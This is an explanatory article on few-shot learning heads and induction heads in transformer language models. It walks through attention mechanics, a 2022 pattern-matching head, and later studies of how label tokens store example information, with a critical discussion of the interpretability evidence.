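# Few-shot learning heads: attention heads that retrieve earlier task examples from a prompt

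## Few-shot prompts, attention heads and induction

A few-shot learning head is a component of some language models that retrieves answers from solved examples in a prompt. When the prompt gives several solved examples of a task and then a new case, the head reads from the answers of the examples most like the new case and passes them on towards the model's output. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported a head of this kind in a model with 13 billion parameters. Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* lists such heads under the same name and gives "pattern matching heads" as an alternative. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithm a neural network runs from its weights and activations.

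### A few-shot prompt

A language model takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that might come next. A few-shot prompt puts this to use by setting out a pattern for the model to continue:

```
The bread was stale and the tea was cold -> bar
We laughed the whole way home -> foo
My train was two hours late again -> bar
The children loved every minute of it -> foo
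The hotel lost our booking ->
```

The first four lines are the examples, each an input and its label. The words foo and bar are the label tokens. The unlabeled sentence on the last line is the query. The model's answer is the token it predicts after the final arrow, and the correct answer is bar.

The odd labels mean that the model has to use the prompt to work out which label goes with which kind of sentence, during a single pass through the network and with no change to the weights. If the labels were "positive" and "negative", a model could get the answer from the query sentence alone, because its training text is full of reviews that use those words. Nothing in that text links foo to a pleasant evening. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, study prompts of this form, with up to twelve examples, in three models of three to four billion parameters.

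Each prompt's score is its margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (natural-log units). At zero the model has no preference between the labels, and at 2 nats it gives the correct one about seven times the probability of the wrong one. The margin is more sensitive than a count of correct answers. If a researcher disables part of a model and the margin falls from 3 nats to 1, the answer is still correct, but the drop shows that the part affected the model's preference.

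### Two meanings of in-context learning

Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for few-shot learning from a prompt, but also for something else. A fair amount of the disagreement about which attention heads matter comes from treating the two as the same.

In-context learning can mean few-shot performance, the sense that GPT-3 made popular in 2020. The model is given some examples of a task and scored on how many new cases it gets right. The term can also mean that later tokens in a document are easier to predict than early ones, because the names, subject and style have already appeared. Olsson and colleagues measure this second sense by comparing the model's loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) at the 50th and 500th tokens. In their trained models with more than one layer, the loss is roughly 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token, so the model gives the true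 token about one and a half times the probability there, on a geometric average. They chose this measure because it does not depend on a choice of task, but they acknowledge that it does not isolate any particular behaviour.

Few-shot accuracy and the difference in loss can depend on different heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabled sets of heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and measured the effect on both. To test few-shot accuracy, they gave each model ten examples and a query, on 19 tasks with 100 prompts each. The heads that mattered most for accuracy had little influence on the difference in loss, while the induction heads described below showed the reverse. Showing that a head lowers the loss on late tokens therefore does not establish that few-shot answers depend on it. In-context learning in the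 broad sense is any improvement in prediction that comes from the prompt without a change to the weights, so it includes both few-shot performance and the lower loss on late tokens.

### The residual stream and the attention head

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model), and then a stack of layers adds more vectors to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back. Because the layers only add, layer 20 can still read what layer 3 wrote, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. After the last layer, a linear map turns the total at a position into one score,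 called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the logits become the probabilities for the next token.

Each position has its own stream. The MLP layers (small feed-forward networks) between the attention layers work on one position at a time. Only attention heads carry information between positions, and in models of this type they carry it only from earlier tokens to later ones, so anything the examples contribute to the answer at the final arrow must get there through attention heads.

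A head does its work with four matrices of weights. Write x_i for the residual stream at the position the head is writing to, and x_j for the stream at a position it might read from, which can be any position up to and including i. Then:

```
query vector    q_i  =  W_Q x_i
key vector      k_j  =  W_K x_j
value vector    v_j  =  W_V x_j

attention weight    A_ij  =  exp(q_i · k_j)  /  Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m)      (m runs from the first token to i)

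output at i     h_i  =  W_O  Σ_j A_ij v_j
```

(The query vector exists at every position, and is a different thing from the query on the last line of a prompt. Working models also usually divide the dot product by the square root of the vector's length in dimensions before they exponentiate; Elhage and colleagues leave this factor out.)

The dot product of a query vector and a key vector is high when the two point the same way. The second formula, a softmax, turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, if three positions have scores of 3, 1 and 0, their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7 and 1, and their weights are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the head reads mostly from the position with the highest score. The weights must sum to one even when no position scores well. In that case, heads tend to put their attention on the first token, which serves as an attention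 sink because its value vector is short enough that reading from it changes little.

The formulas split into two parts that can be studied separately. The query-key part, which determines where the head reads, consists of the score and depends only on W_Q and W_K. The output-value part, the product of W_O and W_V, determines what the head copies from there. The receiving position affects only the query-key part. Once the weights are fixed, the vector copied from position j is the same whichever position receives it.

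This causes visible errors. Suppose one head in a one-layer model completes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", raising the logit of "mind" after "in" and of "bay" after "at". But it copies the same vector from "keep" in both cases, so it must also raise the logits that produce "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors when they read the weights of their one-layer models.

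A head reads from the residual stream at a position, and after a few layers the stream there holds much more than the token at that position. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the stream at "Tower" can come to hold the fact that the building is in Paris, and a later head can move that fact to "in" without copying the word "Tower". In the same way, the position of a label such as "foo" can hold information about the sentence before it.

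### Induction on "Harry Potter … Harry"

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Suppose "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, each name is a single token, and the model has just reached a second "Harry". Two heads in different layers together predict "Potter".

The earlier one is a previous-token head, which attends from every token to the one just before it. At the first "Potter", it reads from "Harry" and writes into the stream the information that the preceding token is "Harry". It relies on position alone, so it would do the same with any other pair of words. The stream at "Potter" now holds both the word itself and the identity of the word before it.

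In a later layer, the induction head's query vector at the second "Harry" encodes "Harry". Its key vectors are computed from the previous-token head's output, so the key at "Potter" encodes the "Harry" before it. That key matches the query, and the position gets most of the attention. The word "Potter" itself affects only the value vector, not the match. The head copies this value to the second "Harry" in a form that raises the logit of "Potter". Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, since the output of one head goes into the keys of another.

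A single attention layer cannot perform induction because the attention score between two positions depends only on the residual streams at those positions. When the first attention layer runs, the stream at "Potter" holds only that token and its position, so no choice of weights can make the score depend on the preceding "Harry". Adding heads to the same layer does not help, because they run in parallel on the same input and cannot use each other's output. The two heads do not have to be in adjacent layers, because the residual stream carries the first head's output forward to later layers.

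Olsson and colleagues tested this reasoning by changing the architecture so that each key vector could blend the key at its own position with the key at the previous position, which gives every head the missing information. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning by the loss measure, which ordinary one-layer models do not. Nanda describes a second route to the same behaviour, which also takes two heads in sequence, for models that keep position information in the residual stream. A head at the second "Harry" attends to the first one and copies its position, and a later head attends to the position after it.

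Induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens, where statistics from the training text could not help, so the circuit is not just a table of common word pairs. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by this test. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing to the output.

The foo and bar prompt has four arrows before the final one, each followed by a label. When a token has several earlier matches, a strict induction head typically spreads its attention over all the tokens that came next. At the final arrow, these are two foos and two bars. The head would therefore make both labels more likely by about the same amount, which helps the model answer with a label but doesn't help it choose between them. To choose, a head needs to match the kind of sentence that came before each label. Olsson and colleagues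 suggest that induction heads in large models do make such looser matches, based on similar meaning or form, while those in small models match identical tokens.

### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest way to find such a head is to look at attention patterns. A researcher runs the model on a few-shot prompt, records the weights A_ij for each head, and picks out the heads that attend from the final arrow to the right labels. This shows where a head attends, but not whether it matters. A head can put most of its weight on a sink and move almost no information, which is why Elhage and colleagues also plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector at that position. A head can also copy something that later layers never use. Conversely, an essential head can have an uninformative pattern. Induction depends on the previous-token head, but that head's pattern looks the same on any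 text and doesn't reveal this role.

Yin and Steinhardt's induction score measures only attention. They feed the model 50 random tokens, repeat the sequence, and record how much attention weight each repeated token puts on the token that followed it the first time. When they left active a different group of heads, which carry a summary of the task, disabling the heads with high induction scores in models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling heads at random.

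A head's direct contribution to the output is a step closer to what the model does. The final residual stream is a sum, and the map from it to the logits is linear (apart from a normalisation step, which researchers usually treat as a fixed scaling), so the logit of "bar" splits into a share for every head and every MLP layer. In Gao and Gao's accounts, the shares add up to within 0.05 nats of the model's own logit on each prompt. A head with a large share raises or lowers the answer's logit by a known amount. This method finds the last step of a circuit and misses any head that works through other heads. The previous-token head might have a share near zero in the logit of "Potter", yet without it the induction head would have nothing to match.

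Ablation asks what happens without the head. The researcher lets the model run, removes the head's output, and compares the answers. Setting the output to zero is the obvious way, but it can do damage of its own. If a head always emits a value near 100 and later layers rely on that as a constant, then zero breaks things for reasons that have nothing to do with the task. Gao and Gao, and Yin and Steinhardt as well, replace the output with its average over many prompts, which takes away what is specific to this prompt and leaves the constant in place. (Averages have their own trouble: if the outputs lie on a circle, their mean is at the centre, where no real output ever falls.)

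If removing a head makes the answers worse, the intact model was using that head. If the answers do not get worse, the conclusion is weaker, because other heads may have compensated. Nanda describes such backup heads in GPT-2 Small. On a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John hands a bag to someone, certain heads copy the name "Mary" to the end. When an experimenter removes one of them, some later heads that had been doing little begin to copy the name more strongly. The test can also overstate a head's role, because damage almost anywhere does some harm. Gao and Gao therefore compare each set of heads with random sets of the same size from the same layers, and repeat the test on fresh prompts that were not used to choose the set. The measure can mislead too. In small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads increased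 in-context learning by their loss measure, apparently because the damaged model predicted ordinary text worse, which left more room for repetition to improve its predictions.

Activation patching is more precise than ablation. The researcher makes a second prompt that matches the one above token for token, except that a complaint of equal length replaces "We laughed the whole way home". A foo now follows a complaint, so the margin for bar on the query should shrink. The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the original with a single activation (say, the output of one head at one position) replaced by its value from the altered run. How far the margin moves towards its altered value shows how much of the difference that activation carries. The format, the other sentences and the labels are the same in both prompts, so the comparison controls for them, which no ablation can do.

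Patching enough of a model guarantees the result. If two prompts differ only in their label tokens, then replacing the keys and values at those tokens in every layer must reproduce the second prompt's answer exactly, in any transformer, because the prompts are otherwise identical. Gao and Gao point this out about their own experiment and draw their conclusions from patches confined to some layers or some heads. Patching also cannot detect a component that behaves the same on both prompts, even if the component is necessary. And it can show that an activation carries the difference between the prompts without showing whether that difference is the class of the sentence or just its wording. To test this, Gao and Gao swap in another sentence of the same class and length, which should leave the answer unchanged if the class is what matters.

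When a model answers "bar" to the sentence about the hotel, it may have learned a new assignment of labels from the prompt, or the examples may only have cued an ability, already acquired in training, to tell good experiences from bad ones. Researchers still disagree about how much of few-shot performance is learning and how much is cueing, and studying the heads that retrieve the labels is one way to investigate the question.

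## The head reported in 2022

To answer the foo and bar prompt, a head would have to attend to the labels of sentences that resemble the query. Olsson and colleagues describe a head that does something like this in their largest model, which has 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. It is one of three heads from that model that pass their random-token test for an induction head. They use the three to show that heads defined by such a narrow test can also do more abstract things. One of the other two repeats text word for word, and the other translates between English, French and German. Chris Olah, an author of the paper, found all three heads and designed the task for the few-shot learning head.

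### Months, colours, animals and fruit

The text for this task is synthetic. Every line has two words, a colon and a digit. The first word is a month or a colour and the second is an animal or a fruit, which makes four templates, and the digit gives the template. A random draw decides the template and the words that fill it. The paper prints a prompt of 28 lines, the last of which is "yellow lion: 2". Sorted by label, these are the 27 lines before it:

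| Label | Template | Earlier lines | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | month, animal | July bird, March snake, April frog, June lion, September lion, March fish (twice), October monkey, July lion, April lion, June monkey | 11 |
| 1 | month, fruit | June grape, January kiwi, September strawberry, October cherry | 4 |
| 2 | colour, animal | purple frog, purple snake, yellow snake, green lizard, blue lizard | 5 |
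| 3 | colour, fruit | blue pear, gray strawberry, purple pineapple, blue cherry, purple strawberry, gray pineapple, yellow kiwi | 7 |

When the model reaches the colon after "yellow lion", it has to get the 2 from these lines.

As with the arrows in the foo and bar prompt, strict induction is no help. A head that spread its attention evenly over the digits after the 27 earlier colons would put 5/27 of it, or 18.5%, on the 2s and 41% on the 0s. Matching a longer stretch of text makes things worse. Olsson and colleagues often see induction heads that match several preceding tokens at once, and here "lion:" has occurred four times, always followed by 0. (The word "yellow" has occurred twice, once on a line with a 2 and once on a line with a 3.)

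The five correct lines, labelled 2, each have both a colour and an animal, so isolating them requires the category of both words. Four of them share no word with "yellow lion". A head that attended equally to the sixteen earlier lines with an animal, and to nothing else, would put 31% of its attention on the correct lines. If it attended equally to the twelve lines with a colour instead, the figure would be 42%.

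Over a range of similar texts, Olsson and colleagues found that the head put about 65% of its attention from the colons on the correct positions. If the four templates are equally common, a head that spread its attention evenly over the earlier digits would get 25%, and one that used only one of the two words would get 50%. It is therefore hard to reach 65% without using both words. They also report that the head often skips a line that shares a word with the current one but has the wrong template. For example, from "January bird" it attends mainly to "April fish" and not to "grey bird". None of these lines is in the printed prompt, so the example presumably comes from another similar text.

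A head can combine the two words without any special machinery. Suppose, purely for illustration, that its attention score for an earlier line goes up by 2 if the first words are of the same kind, and by another 2 if the second words are. Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, the two matches multiply. A line that matches on both words gets a weight of e⁴, about 54.6. A line that matches on one gets e², about 7.4, and a line that matches on neither gets 1. For "yellow lion", five lines match on both, eighteen on one and four on neither, so the share of attention on the 2s is

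```
5 × 54.6 / (5 × 54.6  +  18 × 7.4  +  4 × 1)  ≈  0.67
```

Most of the remaining attention goes to the 0s (20%) and the 3s (13%). Adding two moderately strong matches would therefore produce a figure like the one in the paper. A head that copied the digits in these proportions would clearly favour the correct digit, but the 65% is a share of attention and doesn't directly measure how often the model's answer was correct.

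### The same head on random text

Olsson and colleagues score heads on two tests with random tokens. For prefix matching, they repeat a run of 25 random tokens four times and measure how much of the head's attention goes from each token to the ones that followed its earlier copies. For copying, they use a single run of 25 tokens and compute which logits the head's output raises directly. The copying score ranges from −1, when the head raises only the logits of other tokens in the run, to 1, when it raises only the logit of the token it attends to.

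| Head | Layer, of 40 | Copying | Prefix matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The pattern-matching head has the highest prefix-matching score of the three, above the head chosen to illustrate literal copying. It therefore matches identical tokens as well as templates.

The head is good at telling 25 random tokens apart but passes over a repeated "lion" because the current token identifies the right match only in the random text. At the end of "yellow lion:", the current token is a colon, which matches every earlier line equally well, so something else has to determine where the head attends. In this head, the kinds of the two words before the colon seem to matter more than which words they are.

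Olsson and colleagues place the head at layer 26 in the text but at layer 8 in the table, and their log of later corrections does not resolve the discrepancy. (For the translation head, the text and table agree on layer 7.) Most induction heads in the 40-layer model are in its first half, so layer 8 is more typical, but that does not show it is correct. The depth affects how to interpret the head, because by layer 26 the residual stream contains the results of far more computation than at layer 8, possibly including the answer.

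### Nearest neighbours in the prompt

Olsson and colleagues write the rule for literal induction as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. For the three heads they propose a looser rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], in which A\* only has to be similar to A, and B\* to B, in some internal representation. They call this a "fuzzy nearest neighbor match". Nearest-neighbour classification is an old statistical method that gives a new case the label of the closest stored case. In the prompt above, A is "yellow lion:", the A\*s are lines such as "green lizard:", and B is the digit. The head differs from the textbook method by taking a weighted vote over all the earlier lines.

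The template task uses the looser rule only on the input side, because the label to copy and the label to predict are the same token. This is enough for any few-shot prompt with a fixed set of labels. Translation needs loose matching on the output side too. To continue an English sentence, the translation head attends to the French word after the one that corresponds to the current English word, and makes its English counterpart more likely.

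"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" applies this reading to in-context learning in the broad sense, measured by the lower loss on late tokens. Nearest-neighbour methods improve as they store more cases, because a new case is then more likely to have a close neighbour. A head that works this way should therefore help more later in a text. The paper's full hypothesis is that circuits of this kind account for most in-context learning in large models. This is a much stronger claim than that one such head exists, and the researchers acknowledge that they are "not yet able to prove mechanistically" that induction heads do this in general. They could trace the weights of induction heads in small attention-only models, but had no good way to do so in a large model with MLP layers.

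They have two guesses about why one head would both copy literally and match abstractly. The head may run one general algorithm that includes literal copying as a special case, just as translating English into English repeats the text. Or it may handle different inputs differently, copying literally when it works from the tokens themselves and matching abstractly when it works from the output of earlier layers, where an English word and its French equivalent may already have similar representations. If the two kinds of input can be separated, blocking the abstract ones should impair template matching but not the copying of random text. If the head runs a single algorithm, blocking them would more likely impair both.

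Some evidence from much smaller models suggests that the line between literal and loose induction is blurred. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how his group tested an induction head in two-layer attention-only models. They replaced the head's attention scores with an idealised version that attended only to exact matches and to the first token. This recovered about 65% of the loss that removing the head would cause. Adding exact matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%, so strict matching accounted for about three quarters of the head's contribution. Scherlis also found that the output side of the head did some loose matching between tokens of similar meaning.

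Gao and Gao later similarly described the heads in their circuit that read the labels as, in effect, induction heads keyed on a class.

### The name, and Nanda's argument for a shared space

Olsson and colleagues call their example a pattern-matching head. Nanda, a co-author, uses "few-shot learning head" in his glossary. He defines this as a head that attends from the final token of the current question to the answers of the earlier examples that are more relevant to that question, and adds that these heads are also induction heads. He used the name again in a February interview with AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, where he said he was less involved in the paper than his co-authors.

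The definition is wider than the evidence behind it. A relevant example could have the same topic, call for the same reasoning, or have the same answer, but the 2022 head shows only that an example can count as relevant by having the same template. The definition also requires only a pattern of attention, although the name suggests that few-shot performance depends on these heads.

Nanda has a "current best guess" for why such a head would also copy literally. A head that retrieves information from far back must identify which earlier contexts are relevant to the current one. Relevance sometimes runs in only one direction. In the interview, he gives the example of a scientific paper, where something in the title or abstract may be relevant to most of the text, but not the reverse. To handle one-way relations, a model has to learn something like a lookup table, with an entry for each pair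 of contexts.

When relevance runs in both directions, the model has less to learn if it maps related contexts to similar vectors in a shared space. The dot product of query vector and key vector will then be high for any two of them. Suppose every name in a text is relevant to every other name. With 100 names, a table needs 9,900 entries, one for each ordered pair. With a shared direction that stands for "is a name", the model has only 100 things to learn, because the shared space grows in proportion to the number of items, while the table grows with its square.

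The template task has relations of this second kind. "Purple frog" and "yellow lion" would be equally good guides to each other, so the head can match them by giving similar vectors to all lines with a colour and an animal.

Literal induction then requires little more. Identical contexts map to the same vector, and among vectors of equal length, a vector has its highest dot product with an identical one. In repeated random text, the best match for the current context is therefore its earlier occurrence. Because the model is trained to predict the next token, the head also learns to attend one token past the match, which makes it an induction head. Nanda suspects that training proceeds in the opposite order, with the head starting as an induction head and then loosening its standard for what counts as the same token. He suggests this may also explain why large models have so many induction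 heads, which may run the same algorithm at different levels of abstraction.

This is close to the first of Olsson and colleagues' two guesses, but adds a reason why a model would favour the general algorithm. It explains where a head attends better than it explains what the head copies. Nanda expects a translation head built this way to work equally well from English to English. The translation head in the table attends as predicted on random tokens, with a prefix-matching score of 0.85, but its copying score is only 0.20. Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers have to process its output further, which the copying score would not measure because it counts only direct effects on the logits. The pattern-matching head largely avoids this problem because it can copy the digit unchanged.

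### How much one head can show

The evidence comes from one of the model's 1,600 heads, on one synthetic task. Olsson and colleagues call their three heads anecdotal examples. They chose the heads for their behavior, so the examples don't show how many others behave the same way, or whether this head does anything similar with sentences, where the classes are less clear-cut than months and fruit. Anthropic has not released the model, so no one outside the company can check. Nanda says in the AXRP interview that he found a couple of translation heads in GPT-J, a public model, so abstract matching by induction heads is probably not unique to Anthropic's model. But he had not yet figured out how they worked.

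A more serious gap is that Olsson and colleagues did no ablations in any of their full-scale models. They cite the computation required, since their method runs the model on 10,000 texts for every head at every saved stage of training. Ablating just this head on this task would have taken far less computation and shown whether the model's predictions of the digits got worse. Without that test, the evidence is where the head attends and a plot of its direct contributions to the logits of the digits, so other heads may be mostly responsible for the model's predictions of the digits.

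"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" grades the strength of the evidence from each of its six arguments, separately for small and large models. It rates the evidence from removing induction heads from small attention-only models as "Strong, Causal". It rates the argument from the three example heads as "Plausibility", both for the claim that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models and for the claim that they contribute most of it.

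The attention weights are also consistent with another explanation of the pattern. In the printed prompt, the "2" tokens are exactly the labels of the lines with the right template. If earlier layers had worked out that the answer was 2, the head could find the 2s by matching that answer to the digits, without using the words before them, and so reinforce an answer found elsewhere. This is more plausible for a head at layer 26 than for one at layer 8. The high prefix-matching score is some evidence against it, since it shows that on random text the head matches on what came before a token. Changing the words of an earlier example while keeping its digit would distinguish the two explanations. The head's attention to that digit should fall if it matches on the words and stay the same if it matches on the digit.

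## How each example is stored at its label

In the foo and bar prompt, a head at the final arrow can read an earlier label only through the residual stream at that label token. Before the first layer, the stream at the first "foo" contains no information about the cheerful sentence that precedes it. For the head to favour the labels of sentences like the query, earlier heads must first move information about each sentence, or at least its class, to its label token. A single previous-token head does the equivalent for "Harry Potter", but a sentence is harder because it has several tokens and its class often depends on all of them together.

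### Label words as anchors

In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that label tokens collect information from their examples in early layers and pass it to the final position in later ones. They tested GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion) on classifying texts by sentiment, topic, emotion and question type, with one example per class. To trace information flow in GPT2-XL, they multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight dropped to zero. In the early layers, attention from the label tokens to the text before them scored high, and attention from the final position to the labels scored low. In the later layers, attention from the final position to the labels dominated.

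They then tested whether the model needs to collect this information by setting all attention from label tokens to earlier tokens to zero, five layers at a time. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's answers far more than doing it in the last five, or than doing the same to random non-label words. The results were similar when the labels were unrelated in meaning to the task.

The cut separates a label token from its sentence, the formatting words ("Review:", "Sentiment:") and the token right before it all at once, so it can't show which of these the label token needs. It also seems to disturb more than the content of the examples. For one news article, the model's five most likely next words were "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With the label tokens isolated in the first five layers, they became a line break, "The", "Google", an end-of-text marker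 and "A", although the model still ranked "World" highest among the four labels. In this case, the model had lost the information that the answer should be a label, but could still pick out the right one.

Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the examples and keeping only the activations at a few of their tokens. Keeping only the label tokens failed, because the model then gave common words such as "the" a higher probability than any label. When they also kept the activations at the formatting words, GPT-J averaged 55.6% accuracy, against 56.8% with the full examples. It averaged only 40.8% when given the label and formatting words as plain text, without the sentences, so the activations must have contained some information about the sentences. But the formatting words include the colon right before each label, so that information could have been at the colon rather than the label.

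### The token before the label

*Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) examines that colon in four models, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Falcon with 7 and 40 billion. The tests use six sentence-classification datasets, with 512 test inputs from each and four examples per prompt. The labels are ordinary words such as "positive" and "sports". In the paper's account, the model encodes each input at the token just before its label, merges that encoding into the label token and, at the query, retrieves and copies the labels that match. Most of the detailed measurements come from the larger Llama, which has 80 layers.

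To measure how well a token's residual stream represents the sentence before it, they compare it with the output of BGE M3, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. Because the two models' vectors aren't directly comparable, they compare which inputs each model places near one another. For each of the 512 inputs, they list the 64 others with the most similar residual streams at the colon and the 64 that BGE M3 places closest. The kernel alignment is the share of entries the two lists have in common, averaged over all inputs. Two unrelated lists would share 64/512 of their entries, or 0.125.

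At the network's input, the colon scores exactly that, since every colon is the same token. Its score rises over roughly the first 28 layers and then stays high. Label tokens start with an advantage because inputs with the same label begin with the same vector, and BGE M3 also tends to put inputs of the same class near each other. With two equal classes, both lists would then come from the same 256 inputs, and chance would give an overlap of 0.25. The label tokens still represent the sentence less well than the colon does.

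A high alignment shows that the colon holds a general description of the sentence, but not that the description includes the class the task asks for. For that, Cho and colleagues use a centroid classifier. They take 256 labelled inputs, average the streams at the colon for each class, and assign a new input to the class with the closest average. The method is so simple that it works only if the classes already form fairly separate clusters. At layer 34 it is right 84.3% of the time, against 66.2% for the model's own answers. (The classifier has 256 labelled inputs to work from and the model has four, so this isn't a fair contest, but it does show that the class is there to be read.)

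The encoding also improves with the number of earlier examples, as measured by alignment at the colon. With no examples, the model encodes hard-to-predict texts less well than others, but with eight examples this difference disappears. An example can therefore help the model encode a later input, even if the model doesn't copy the example's label.

### Merging the sentence into the label

A head that reads the label tokens can use an encoding at the colon only if something moves it one position along. With arbitrary labels ("A", "B", "C"), Cho and colleagues find that the alignment between the colon at one layer and the label token at the next layer rises slowly, then jumps once the encoding at the colon has levelled off. Around the same depth, many heads attend from the label token to the token just before it, with at least five times the weight of uniform attention.

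These heads copy even when the label is wrong. When the researchers put "negative" after a positive review, they counted almost the same number of such heads in each layer. The copying isn't specific to labels either, since attention from a token to its predecessor is about as strong elsewhere in the prompt. The heads look like the previous-token heads of the induction circuit.

To find out what the label token holds, they train a centroid classifier on streams at the colon and apply it to streams at the label token. They include wrong labels because, after a correct one, the classifier might simply respond to the word "positive". When the label names one class and the sentence belongs to the other, the classifier still recovers the sentence's class with high accuracy until about layer 35. A classifier trained on the label tokens recovers the label. The label token therefore holds both the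 sentence's class and the label, in a form that a linear method can separate.

The class of the sentence is easier to read at the label token than at the colon when the label is right, and harder when the label is wrong. Cho and colleagues suggest that information about the sentence and information about the label partly overlap, and that this gives a model some protection against mislabelled examples.

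Cutting connections in Llama 3 8B gives less clear results. The model is right 68.6% of the time with four examples and 50.7% with none, so the examples add about 18 points. Blocking attention from the colons to the example sentences in every layer lowers accuracy by 30.6 points, to below its level with no examples. Blocking attention from the label tokens to the colons lowers it by only 3.4 points. Cutting equally many random connections lowers it by 1.6 and 0.2 points, respectively. If the label tokens got information about their sentences only through the colons, blocking their attention to the colons should have removed most of the 18 points.

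Cho and colleagues nevertheless present their account as a correction to Wang and colleagues, who held that label tokens collect information directly from the text. Their evidence comes from prompts that leave out the query's correct label. Accuracy on these prompts is already low, at 33.4%, and blocking attention from the colons to the examples' sentences lowers it to about 2%. They argue that blocking this attention should have done much less harm if label tokens collected information directly from the sentences.

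The result shows that the model relies on the colons. It is weaker evidence about the label tokens, because the cut also leaves the colons without the sentence information that would tell them apart. The researchers suggest that later heads may then match one colon with another regardless of content, which could make the model fail even if its label tokens held the sentence information. Given this possibility and the loss of only 3.4 points, the label tokens may also collect information directly from the sentences.

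Both accounts agree that label tokens hold information about their examples which later layers use, and patching supports this. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared patching the activations at the answers of all the examples with patching a task vector, a single activation that summarises the task. Patching the answers gave higher accuracy, even when they averaged the task vector over a whole dataset. In a task that drew on the model's factual knowledge, the information seemed to start out spread over the answers and converge on a single vector in later layers. They saw no such convergence in a categorisation task.

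### Exchanging the labels

Gao and Gao's preprint examines the contents of the label token in more detail. Their models are smaller than any of Cho and colleagues' (Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, with 36 layers each, and Llama-3.2-3B, with 28), and the task is narrower. The prompts for the experiments below have two classes, such as animals and food, English and Spanish, or good and bad experiences, and most of the labels are arbitrary. Some prompts use nonsense words, such as "kludom trolom blidom" with the label quil and "tratak grodak gridak" with the label zorp, so that only the word endings distinguish the classes. But the experiments are much more tightly controlled, because most of them patch activations between two prompts that differ in only one respect.

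In one such pair, the sentences are the same but foo and bar are swapped throughout. The correct answer therefore changes, and the margin for the original answer falls by 7.18 nats in Qwen, 5.55 in SmolLM3 and 4.92 in Llama. A shift of 7.18 nats changes the odds between the two labels by a factor of about 1,300. Patching the keys and values at the label tokens in every layer from the swapped prompt into the original run reproduces these shifts exactly.

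Even a transformer with random weights would pass this test, because every other position starts out the same in both prompts and, in each layer, now reads the keys and values it would read in the exchanged prompt.

When a patch covers only some layers, or only the values, the remaining keys and values at the label tokens still come from the original prompt, so the answer depends on which ones the model uses. In SmolLM3, patching keys and values in layers 21–29 alone shifts the margin by −2.94 of the full −5.55 nats. In Qwen, patching just the values in those layers gives 86% of the full shift. Qwen's heads share keys and values in groups of four, and three of the 72 groups in these nine layers account for about half of the effect. The label's identity therefore reaches the answer mainly through the upper-layer values at the label tokens.

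### Changing one sentence

The companion experiment keeps the labels but replaces one sentence, so that the label "foo" follows a complaint instead of a compliment. In Qwen, with six examples in the prompt, this reduces the margin by 2.87 nats. Although the experiment uses different models, it is close to the test that would show whether the head reported in 2022 matched the words of earlier lines or only their digits.

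Here the label token is the same word in both prompts. A patch confined to the label tokens leaves the original sentence in place, so if it moves the answer, those tokens must have stored something about the sentence. Gao and Gao attribute −2.35 of the −2.87 nats to the keys at the label tokens in layers 21–29, although their list of effects describes the same patch as covering keys and values together. The clearer separation comes from patching the keys or the values of eight reader heads, the upper-layer heads that attend most sharply from the final arrow to the matching labels:

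| Difference between the two prompts (Qwen) | Full shift in margin | Keys of the eight heads | Values of the eight heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels exchanged | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| One sentence changed to the other class | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

Changing the label acts through the values, and changing the sentence acts through the keys. The eight heads account for only 30% of one shift and 19% of the other, so most of each effect comes from other heads, but the split between values and keys is clear. An induction head has the same split, with the kind of sentence here in place of "Harry" and foo in place of "Potter".

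When Gao and Gao instead swapped in another sentence of the same class and length, the margin changed by only +0.08 nats, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to +0.23, and no patch from such a prompt changed it by more than 0.06. This is compatible with the fuller encoding that Cho and colleagues describe, because a label token may hold a good deal of information about its sentence even though only the class seems to affect the answer in this task.

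The clearest numbers are all from Qwen. The same change of sentence lowers the margin by 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 in Llama. Llama's margin with six examples is only about 0.40 nats, so the drop is more than half of it.

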